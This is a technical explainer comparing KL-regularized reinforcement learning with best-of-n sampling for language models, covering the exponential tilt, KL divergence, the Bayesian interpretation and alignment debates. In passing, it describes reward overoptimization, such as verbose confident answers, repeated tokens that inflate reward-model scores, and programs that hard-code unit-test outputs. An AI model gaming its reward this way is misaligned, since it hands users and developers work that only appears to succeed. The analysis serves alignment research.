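# KL-regularized reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection: is training on a reward the same as picking the best sample?

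## What are the two methods, and why compare them?

KL-regularized reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection are two ways of getting higher-scoring answers out of a language model. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Best-of-n selection draws n answers to the same prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the top score, without changing the weights. RL is a standard stage in training chatbots. *BOND* (2024), a later attempt to train the benefits of best-of-n into a model, traces the method to a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues and describes it as simple but computationally demanding.

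The two methods operate very differently, but researchers compare them because, in theory, both shift probability from the original model's low-scoring answers to its high-scoring ones.

### A language model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random draw picks one. Multiplying these probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, set out:

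π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer of T tokens. For a fixed prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over complete answers, which RL researchers call a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before optimization. Developers have usually trained it to imitate human-written demonstrations.

### Where the scores come from

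A reward r(x, y) is a number attached to an answer. One common source is a reward model, which developers fit to human comparisons. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments: asked who the South African president is, one system answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. Given many such pairs, the usual procedure fits scores so that

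P(rater prefers y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

A gap of one point means that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points means about 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these percentages, because they depend only on the gap. The reward model is typically a language model too, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

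The other source is a verifier, an automatic checker that passes or fails an answer, such as a unit test for code or an answer key for a maths problem. The reward is then 1 or 0. This removes the noise of human opinion, but Liu and colleagues point out that passing answers may be rare on hard problems and that a pass covers only a narrow part of quality. An answer key, for example, does not measure tone or safety.

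The score that a method optimizes is a proxy reward, whatever its source. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) defines the gold reward as one that perfectly reflects the user's preferences. In practice, developers have only a proxy that agrees with the gold reward on most ordinary answers.

Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward so far that the gold reward falls. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* quotes a description of this pattern, in which optimizing the proxy makes the true objective "get better, then get worse". Overoptimization differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same kind. An overoptimized model still scores well on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks the goal. Lambert's examples include long, confident but unhelpful answers and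 repeated rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's output. Verifiers can be overoptimized too. For example, a program can pass all its unit tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, without solving the problem.

Lambert describes an experiment that shows the effect without a gold reward. In 2022, Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and ran RL against only one of the models. Scores from both models rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used for training no longer carried over to the other.

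### Measuring the distance from the original model

To compare the two methods fairly one needs a measure of how far each has moved from the reference policy. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over answers drawn from the new policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

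Suppose a model has just two possible answers to "What is 17 × 24?", namely 408, which is right, and 418. The reference policy gives 408 with probability 0.2. After optimization the probability is 0.9. Then

KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.35 − 0.21 ≈ 1.15 nats

A policy that always answered 408 would have a KL divergence of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats from the reference policy, and an unchanged policy would have a divergence of zero. The order of the two policies matters. Averaging over the reference policy's answers instead of the new one's gives about 1.36 nats, so KL is not strictly a distance, although people in the field talk about it as one. It is also infinite if the new policy can give an answer that has probability zero under the reference policy.

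Nobody can sum over all possible answers of a real model, so the KL has to be estimated from samples. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from the same course, Lambert samples an answer from the model in training, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under that model and under the reference policy, and subtracts the second total from the first. The average difference over many answers estimates the KL. Practitioners watch this number during a run because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

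### One prompt, two procedures

KL-regularized RL looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over the policy's own answers and β sets the price of each nat. Take the arithmetic question again, with a verifier and β = 0.1, at a point in training where the probability of 408 has risen from 0.2 to 0.3. The model samples an answer, 408, and the verifier returns 1. The software subtracts the penalty for this answer, 0.1 · ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.04, which leaves 0.96. Had the model sampled 418, the verifier would have returned 0 and the penalty term would have added about 0.01, since that answer has become less likely than it was.

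The algorithm then compares the answer's reward with an expected reward. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the dominant algorithm for this job, a second learned function estimates the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), common with verifiers, uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. If the answer did better than expected, the algorithm changes the weights slightly to make its tokens more likely, and if it did worse, less likely. PPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy. Each step achieves very little, and a run that Lambert shows goes through roughly a million sampled answers. Because all prompts share the same weights, an update on this question also slightly changes how the model answers others.

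In best-of-n with n = 10, the reference policy writes ten answers to the question, the verifier checks each, and the procedure returns one that passes, if there is one. Each draw has a 0.2 chance of success, so at least one of the ten is right with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, close to what the trained policy in the KL example achieves with a single answer. The weights don't change, so the next person to ask the same question triggers ten more draws. The procedure doesn't need access to the weights either. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) observes that samples and scores are enough for this family of methods, so best-of-n works on a model that a company offers only through a paid interface. The reward is also easy to change, since a new scorer takes effect with the next answer.

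RL takes a lot of compute before anyone uses the model, but afterward it generates only one answer per prompt. Best-of-10 skips this training and instead generates and scores ten answers for every prompt. If a training run takes as much compute as generating nine million answers, it breaks even with best-of-10 after a million prompts, ignoring the compute for scoring. The case for training is much stronger at larger n. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed an n of almost 10,000, which they call impractical for deployment, to reach the far end of the range they studied.

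This is called amortization. Training does the work of selection once, so that a single later sample resembles a selected one. The term comes from accounting, where it means spreading a cost over time, and statisticians borrowed it for a similar method called amortized inference. Beren Millidge, in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, contrasts it with direct optimization, in which a system searches afresh for a solution to each new problem, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. An amortized system has learned a mapping from problems to solutions and applies it. A reader commented under the essay that training a language model with RL on a reward model amortizes the sampling and filtering that would otherwise be repeated at every use.

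### Why the comparison matters for safety

Best-of-n seems to be a mild form of optimization because it can multiply the probability of any answer by at most n. It only returns answers sampled from the reference policy. If that policy produces some kind of harmful answer once in a million draws, the chance that best-of-16 returns one is at most sixteen in a million, however high its score. RL has no n, so the procedure itself does not impose this limit.

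If RL is only a more efficient form of selection, a trained model behaves like a best-of-n sampler for some n, and we can use what we know about the original model to limit how badly the trained one can go wrong. If RL does something else, relying on the comparison would give us false confidence in those limits.

Alignment researchers debated this in December 2022 in the comments on a forum post by Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). A commenter, davidad, argued that RL is more dangerous than best-of-n because it can increase the features that impress human raters without the quality that usually comes with them, whereas filtering finished answers keeps the two together. Buck replied that RL with a KL penalty ends up only reweighting the original model's answers, and he saw no reason why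 this should be worse than best-of-n, though he was uneasy about relying on the penalty for this argument. Another commenter, Erik Jenner, wondered whether filtering only seems safer because people never filter very hard.

Unlike davidad, Millidge worries more about direct optimization, because with enough computing power its behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, while an amortized system tends to stay near its training data. The two views can be reconciled because direct optimizers differ widely in how much they search. A chess program may examine millions of positions, while best-of-16 examines sixteen answers. How much a method searches and how far it moves from the reference policy probably matter more than whether it is called direct or amortized.

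This also means that we learn little from comparing the methods at different KL distances. According to Lambert, algorithms such as PPO typically move a model much further in KL than best-of-n does. If an RL-trained model then shows more overoptimization, the cause may be the method or just the greater distance.

One question is whether the two methods match in their ideal forms. The exact optimum of KL-regularized RL, called the exponential tilt, has a known formula, and so does the distribution of answers that best-of-n returns. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found the two essentially equivalent after a particular transformation of the reward that preserves the ranking of answers. With the original reward, how closely they match varies, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*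 (2026) studies the conditions under which the gap closes.

Another question is whether real training, which is a finite run of small updates, reaches the theoretical optimum. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods on summarization and safety, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. Many developers also no longer aim for that optimum. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models from 2026, contain no KL penalty, so the assumption behind Buck's reply doesn't hold for them.

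The last is what happens when the reward is wrong. Sampling is also vulnerable to this. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, warn that a larger n can amplify errors in the score and lead to overoptimization, and they propose ways of choosing n with that in mind. It is still an open question whether training finds errors that sampling would miss at the same KL. Lambert considers verifiers much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, which is partly why developers feel able to drop the KL penalty and optimize harder. But even a correct verifier rewards a model as much for repeating one reliable solution as for keeping several, so hard training against it could reduce the variety that best-of-n depends on.

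## What does the optimal KL-regularized policy look like?

For a fixed prompt, exactly one policy maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy: the exponential tilt. Its formula is short:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. The formulas omit the prompt x because it stays the same.

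### Deriving the tilt

The proof needs only algebra. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z

Now put this expression in place of the reward in the objective. The KL penalty is also an average over the policy's own answers, so everything fits inside one average:

E[ β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

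E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training maximizes the left side. On the right, β · ln Z depends on the reference policy, the rewards and β, but not on π, so training cannot change it. The other term subtracts a KL divergence, which is zero when π equals the tilt and positive for every other policy. The tilt is therefore the only policy that maximizes the left side.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), a paper on training agents, calls this result the Gibbs variational principle and credits it to Donsker and Varadhan (1975).

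In the identity, KL(π ‖ π_ref) measures how far the model has moved from where it started, and KL(π ‖ π*) measures how far it still is from the optimum. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes, the identity is exact, so a policy falls short of the best possible score by β times KL(π ‖ π*).

### An example with three answers

Suppose the reference policy can give three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, and the best is also the rarest. The calculation below uses β = 0.5.

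| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.133 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.847 | 0.350 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 54.60 | 2.730 | 0.517 |

The products sum to Z ≈ 5.277. The mean reward rises from 0.35 under the reference policy to 1.385 under the tilted policy, at a KL divergence of 1.106 nats. The objective is then 1.385 − 0.5 · 1.106 ≈ 0.832, which equals 0.5 · ln 5.277, as the identity requires.

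An unchanged model scores 0.35 on this objective. A model that always answers C gets the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the unchanged model is ln 20 ≈ 3.00 nats, so it scores only about 0.50. The optimal policy still gives the worst answer about 13% of the time, because removing that answer completely would increase the KL penalty more than the expected reward.

Always answering C still beats leaving the model alone, which matters when a network cannot represent the tilt exactly. Training then looks for the closest policy the network can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that at small β this search tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A network can easily learn to repeat one answer, because it only has to favour a single token at each position, but it may be unable to represent the right mixture of many answers. The paper offers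 this as a qualitative prediction, and if it is right, a KL penalty does not guarantee varied answers.

### What β controls

The same three answers at other values of β show the whole range.

| β | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β → ∞ | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.648 | 0.283 | 0.069 | 0.42 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.385 | 1.106 |
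| 0.1 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | 2.00 | 2.993 |
| β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.996 |

When β is very large, every factor exp(r/β) is close to 1 and the tilt is nearly the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the highest reward outweighs all the others. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes both limits and adds that the policies in between achieve the highest possible mean reward for their KL from the reference. This makes the tilt the natural standard for judging both RL and best-of-n.

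To see why, suppose some policy stayed within 1.106 nats of the reference policy and had a mean reward above 1.385. At β = 0.5, its reward would be higher than the tilt's and its penalty no larger, so it would score higher on the penalized objective. That is impossible, because the derivation showed that the tilt maximizes this objective.

A fixed KL budget therefore leads to the same family of policies as a fixed penalty. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) goes through the standard proof, which uses a Lagrange multiplier λ and subtracts λ times the amount by which KL exceeds the budget. This gives the penalized objective with λ in place of β, plus a constant. In the example, each budget between 0 and 2.996 nats corresponds to one value of β. A larger budget doesn't increase the reward further because the model already gives the best answer every time. With many prompts, a single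 β corresponds to a budget for the average KL. The model moves further on prompts where the rewards differ a lot and hardly at all where they are nearly equal.

Practitioners have used both versions. According to Lambert's lecture on regularization, *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL and adjusted β automatically during training. β rose by at most 2% per step when the measured KL was above the target and fell when it was below.

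### The tilt, one token at a time

The tilt reweights complete answers, but a language model picks each token before the rest of the answer is generated. Suppose A and B begin with "Yes" and C begins with "No". The reference policy starts with "No" 5% of the time, and the optimal policy must do so 51.7% of the time, even though the reward is given only after the last token.

Under the optimal policy, a token's probability is its reference probability times a factor that depends on what can follow it. This factor is the average of exp(r/β) over completions sampled from the reference policy after that token, divided by the same average taken before the token. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* computes these factors exactly for models in which each token depends only on the one before, by working backward from the end of the answer. A real language model has too many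 possible continuations for this, so training can only approximate the factors from samples.

Simple adjustments to the next-token probabilities don't generally produce the optimal policy. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, study the case where the reward is the reference policy's own log-probability for the answer. The tilt then raises every answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. At β = 1, the example's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become about 0.883, 0.113 and 0.005, regardless of the answers' quality. Tomihari and Sato show that lowering the sampling temperature generally gives a different distribution, because it sharpens each next-token choice separately and ignores how varied the continuations of each token are.

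### Answers the reference policy never gives

The tilt multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so an answer that the reference policy cannot give still has probability zero. The objective also rules out such answers, because giving one any probability makes the KL penalty infinite. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) makes this restriction explicit by maximizing only over distributions that add no new outcomes.

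Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so the practical limit is how rare an answer is under the reference policy. An answer with a reference probability of one in a billion needs a reward advantage of β · ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7β to become as likely as an answer that the reference policy almost always gives. At β = 0.5, that is about 10 points. If all rewards lie within a range of R points, the optimal policy can multiply an answer's reference probability by at most exp(R/β). The corresponding bound for best-of-n is a factor of n. The exp(R/β) bound can be very loose. For a pass/fail reward (R = 1) and β = 0.1, it is about 22,000.

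*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a stylized case in which the tilt goes wrong. A model almost always gives a good answer but, with a small probability, gives a bad one that the proxy reward overrates. If the bad answers have a total probability of 0.001 and score one point above the good one, their share under the tilt is 0.7% at β = 0.5, about half at β = 0.145 and 96% at β = 0.1. The proxy would look fine in an ordinary check on samples from the original model, because it scores 999 answers in 1,000 correctly. Better training would not help, because the tilt is the correct solution to the problem as posed.

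### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probability of each possibility before seeing some evidence. It multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, and rescales the results to get the posterior. In the tilt, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the "evidence" is the supposition that the answer is good.

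A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so this reading requires rewards of zero or less. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on the broader framework, points out that we can subtract the maximum reward from every reward. The tilt stays the same because the shift cancels when we divide by Z. In the example, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the likelihoods become 0.018, 0.135 and 1.

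Rejection sampling can also carry out this inference. It draws an answer from the reference policy, keeps it with a probability equal to its likelihood, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The kept answers follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the example, this takes about ten draws per kept answer. Selection can therefore reach the exact optimum of KL-regularized RL without training, although best-of-n gives a somewhat different mixture of answers.

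Training approximates the same posterior by variational inference. It searches for the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior among those the model can represent. By the identity above, this is the same as maximizing the KL-regularized objective. Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of this view as separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. If a trained model behaves badly, the target may be wrong, as with the overrated answers, or the training may have failed to reach it.

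The weak point of this view is its likelihood, an exponential of the reward. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls this choice peculiar and arbitrary, and says people accept it for its mathematical convenience. It is less arbitrary for reward models fitted to human comparisons. Under the usual formula for these models, exp(r(y) − r(y′)) is the odds that a rater prefers y to y′. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the relative odds of y and y′ by this number, as if one rater's verdict were the evidence. At β = 0.5, it applies the same factor twice, as if there were two such verdicts. But the theory doesn't determine how many verdicts to count, and Korbak and colleagues admit that their view gives little guidance on such settings.

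They also list an observation they could not explain, from Bai and colleagues in 2022, that mean reward during RLHF grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The tilt partly explains this, because if rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt raises the mean by exactly σ · √(2 · KL). But a model partway through training need not be a tilt, so the formula does not fully explain the observation.

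### Without the penalty

Without the KL term, the objective is the expected reward, and any policy that gives only top-scoring answers is optimal. An optimal policy therefore always gives the best answer if there is only one, and can split probability in any way among answers that tie for best. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes the tied case for pass/fail rewards, where the reference policy restricted to correct answers is only one of many optima.

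Even a tiny penalty singles out the policy that preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among equally rewarded answers, because equal rewards give equal factors. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) stress this point in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. If B also had a reward of 2, it would remain five times as likely as C however small β became. At β = 0, the setting in the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes, the objective no longer favors preserving these relative probabilities. Any variety that survives comes from where training started and how it proceeded.

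Korbak and colleagues regard the unpenalized optimum as a flaw in the objective. They call it distribution collapse, and cite reports of less fluent and less varied output in tasks from translation to code generation. More exploration or a perfect reward would not fix it, because the optimum would still be a single answer. They consider this undesirable in a language model, even if that answer is the best one.

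Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment under the forum version of the paper. He argued that people often want the single answer that looks best given what the model knows, and that the best action is not a random one. In his view, someone who wants ten different answers should reward variety directly, because staying close to text from the web is an odd way to get it. The paper partly addresses this point. It acknowledges that people may care only about the best output for a translation or a summary, but says that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that methods which combine many samples often do better than the single most likely output.

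Much of this disagreement depends on how much one trusts the reward. With a perfect reward and one answer per prompt, Christiano's argument seems right, and the 13% of bad answers in the example bring no benefit. With a proxy, the prior holds information that the reward lacks. Korbak argued this in reply, suggesting that human text may already roughly match human preferences. Another commenter doubted that people could ever give reliable feedback on something like truthfulness. Christiano himself valued the penalty because it kept the policy from changing too fast for the reward model to keep up.

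### Agents in a random environment

So far, all the randomness has come from the model's own choice of tokens. An agent that searches the web or talks to a customer also receives text it does not control, so the Bayesian reading needs a correction in that case.

Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 5 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 1 in 22,000 and otherwise nothing. The reference policy picks each option half the time, and β = 1. This simplifies an example from Andrew Liu's *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The gamble pays less than 0.001 on average. But exact Bayesian inference weights every possible course of events by exp(r), including the chance outcome of the gamble. The sure option gets a weight of e⁵ ≈ 148, while the gamble gets about e²⁰/22,000 ≈ 22,000, almost all of it from the jackpot. The posterior probability of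 the gamble is therefore more than 99%.

If we learn that things went very well, we can correctly infer that the agent probably gambled and won, but that doesn't make gambling a good policy. The gamble almost always pays off in the posterior, but in reality it pays off once in 22,000 tries. Levine describes the error as assuming that the agent can influence its environment as well as its own actions, which makes it risk-seeking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the error the same way.

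The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and optimize only the agent's choices. Each option is then weighted according to its average value, and the gamble's share falls to about 0.7%. The resulting policy, called soft-optimal, is the optimum of KL-regularized RL. It is also a variational approximation to the Bayesian posterior, meaning the closest match among policies that leave the environment's probabilities unchanged. When the environment is deterministic, as when an agent uses a calculator, the soft-optimal policy matches the posterior exactly.

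Liu adds a statistical reason to prefer the soft-optimal policy. The exact posterior depends on whether a very rare jackpot exists, and finding out takes a huge number of trials. When the jackpot is worth 32 times β, no method with fewer than about three million samples per action can reliably estimate how often the exact posterior gambles. In simulations with smaller jackpots, eight samples were enough to estimate the soft-optimal policy well. The proofs cover small environments with known rewards, which are far from the setting of a language model on the web, but rare jackpots are hard to detect in larger environments too.

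Randomness also makes training differ from selection. If a developer applies rejection sampling to an agent's finished runs, the accepted runs follow the exact posterior, so in the example nearly all of them are winning gambles. This is harmless if the developer only wants a run's output, such as a working program. But a model that learns to imitate the actions in those runs will also gamble, and it won't have the luck that got those runs selected.

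## How close is best-of-n to that optimum at equal KL?

No policy has a higher mean reward than the exponential tilt at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, so best-of-n can at most match it. Best-of-n does match it with a pass/fail verifier. It falls very slightly short when only the ranking of answers counts, and noticeably short when a few rare answers are much better than the rest.

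### The distribution of the best answer

For an answer y to a prompt, let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that the draw scores strictly lower. F(y) is the answer's reward quantile. An answer with F(y) = 0.95 scores at least as high as 95% of draws from the reference policy.

The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws score no higher than y. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability F(y)^n. In the same way, F⁻(y)^n is the probability that even the best draw scores lower than y. The difference between the two is the probability that best-of-n returns y:

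π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this for answers that all have different rewards. If some answers tie, the formula still holds when the ties are broken by any fixed order.

For the three answers in the previous section, F is 0.70 for A, 0.95 for B and 1 for C. Best-of-9 returns A only if all nine draws are A, which has probability 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.040. It returns B with probability 0.95⁹ − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.590, and C the rest of the time.

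| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Best-of-9 | Tilt, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.700 | 0.040 | 0.133 |
| B | 1 | 0.250 | 0.590 | 0.350 |
| C | 2 | 0.050 | 0.370 | 0.517 |

Long answers allow a simpler formula. Even if a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only about one in 38,000, so the same text hardly ever turns up twice among a few draws. F and F⁻ are then almost equal. In the limit of a continuous reward, Gui and colleagues give the ratio of new to old probability as

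π_n(y) / π_ref(y) = n · F(y)^(n−1)

With n = 4, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes four times as likely, one at the median becomes half as likely, and one at the 10th percentile becomes 1/250 as likely.

### Best-of-n is itself a tilt

The factor n · F^(n−1) equals n · exp((n−1) · ln F), which has the form of the exponential tilt with reward ln F(y), β = 1/(n−1) and Z = 1/n. Best-of-n therefore exactly solves a KL-regularized RL problem whose reward is the logarithm of the answer's quantile instead of its score. *BOND* derives this identity and adds a small correction to the reward for cases where the same answer can appear twice.

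The identity matches each n to a KL penalty β. With reward measured on the log-quantile scale, best-of-2 corresponds to β = 1, best-of-11 to β = 0.1 and best-of-101 to β = 0.01.

On this scale, moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd is worth as much as moving from the median to the top, since both double F. Best-of-n is therefore much better at avoiding bad answers than at finding exceptional ones. *BOND* conjectures, but does not prove, that flaws in the reward do less damage because of this and because the quantile ignores the size of the scores.

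### Why no answer gains more than n-fold

The n-fold cap mentioned earlier follows from the formula for π_n. The difference between two nth powers factors into (F − F⁻), which is the answer's reference probability, and a sum:

π_n(y) / π_ref(y) = F^(n−1) + F^(n−2) · F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(n−1)

The sum has n terms, each at most 1, so the ratio is at most n. This bound also holds for groups of answers, such as all answers containing a certain kind of mistake, and for any rule that chooses among the n samples, because a rule can only return an answer that was drawn.

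*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds Rényi divergences for best-of-n. This family of measures includes KL and, in the limit of infinite order, the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. In that limit, the bound tends to ln n, the same cap.

The tilt on the raw reward has no such limit. At β = 0.5 it makes C 10.3 times as likely as under the reference policy, a larger increase than any rule for choosing among nine samples could produce. If C's reward were 4 instead of 2, the tilt would return C 98% of the time, nearly 20 times as often as the reference policy, while best-of-9 would still return it 37% of the time.

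### With a verifier, the two methods coincide

When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, best-of-n returns a random passing draw if there is one, and a random failing draw otherwise. Like the tilt, it moves probability from failing answers to passing ones but keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities within each group. The two methods therefore produce the same distribution when they have the same pass rate.

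In the arithmetic example, where the reference policy is right 20% of the time, best-of-10 is right 89.3% of the time. The tilted policy has the same distribution at β ≈ 0.285. Neither method has an advantage here at equal KL, for any n.

But the n that matches a given β varies by prompt. At β = 0.1, the tilt on the arithmetic question matches best-of-39. On a harder problem that the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts, the same β gives a pass rate of 95.7%, which best-of-n needs about 3,100 draws to match. So even if RL reaches its ideal optimum, the trained model may be equivalent to best-of-n with n in the thousands on the prompts where good answers were rarest, and the n-fold cap then guarantees very little.

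### How far best-of-n moves from the reference policy

For continuous rewards, the KL divergence of best-of-n has a short formula. Averaging the logarithm of n · F^(n−1) over the answers that best-of-n returns gives

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = ln n + (n−1) · E[ln F]

where E is the average over winning answers. For a single draw from the reference policy, F is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which means that −ln F follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winning draw has the largest F and so the smallest −ln F. The smallest of n independent exponential variables with mean 1 has a mean of 1/n, so E[ln F] is −1/n and

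KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = ln n − (n−1)/n

This gives 0.636 nats for n = 4, 1.835 for n = 16, and 5.909 for n = 1,000. The formula doesn't depend on the model or the reward, so for a given n the KL is the same for every prompt.

OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* presents this formula and explains why ln n is a natural first guess. Best-of-n roughly samples from the top 1/n of the distribution, and sampling only from that part would give a KL of exactly ln n. The true value is up to one nat lower because the best sample sometimes falls outside the top 1/n. The post also notes that KL grows slowly with n. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, so best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimization.

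OpenAI stated that the formula assumes a distribution with no point masses, meaning that no single answer has a probability above zero. Many later papers used the formula without this condition. Beirami and colleagues show that for real models, which have finitely many possible answers, the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a fair coin, with heads earning 1 and tails 0. Best-of-n returns heads with probability 1 − 1/2^n, and the KL never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, because no method can more than double the probability of heads. The formula gives 1.835 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

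The formula's error depends on how likely the winning answer was under the reference model. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no answer has a reference probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats, which is negligible for long, varied texts. When n times the winner's reference probability is well above 1, the error grows without limit. They also tested Gemma 9B, a small open model from Google, on a few prompts. On questions whose answers vary little, such as the capital of France, the formula's value was clearly too high when n was about 20.

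For the three answers and n = 9, the formula gives 1.308 nats, while the true KL is 1.131. In the arithmetic example with best-of-10, the formula gives 1.403 and the true KL is 1.120. Published comparisons that use the formula to calculate the KL of best-of-n therefore overstate its distance from the reference policy, which makes it look less efficient than it is. The error matters most for short answers and verifiable tasks.

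### Rewards that depend only on rank

The simplest fair comparison uses a reward that is uniform on [0, 1] under the reference policy. Each answer's reward then equals its quantile, and a policy's mean reward is its win rate, the probability that its answer beats one drawn from the reference policy.

Best-of-n has a mean reward of n/(n + 1) in this case. Suppose we draw n + 1 answers, pick the best of the first n, and compare it with the last one. Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best overall, so the pick beats the last answer with probability n/(n + 1). Gui and colleagues also work out the mean reward and KL of the tilt, so the two methods can be compared at equal KL.

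| n | KL (nats) | Mean reward, best-of-n | Mean reward, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.985 | 0.985 |

The gap is below one percentage point at n = 2 and too small to show after rounding by n = 16. For larger n, the tilt at the same KL has a β close to 1/(n+1), so its mean reward is about 1 − β, or almost exactly n/(n+1). Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is essentially optimal for win rate.

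The tilt and best-of-n can have similar averages but return different mixtures of answers. At the KL of best-of-4, the tilt returns an answer from the worst tenth 0.47% of the time, compared with 0.01% for best-of-4. But it also returns an answer from the best tenth 39% of the time, compared with 34% for best-of-4. The log-quantile reward causes this difference. A developer who mainly wants to avoid terrible answers could reasonably prefer best-of-4, although its average is a little lower.

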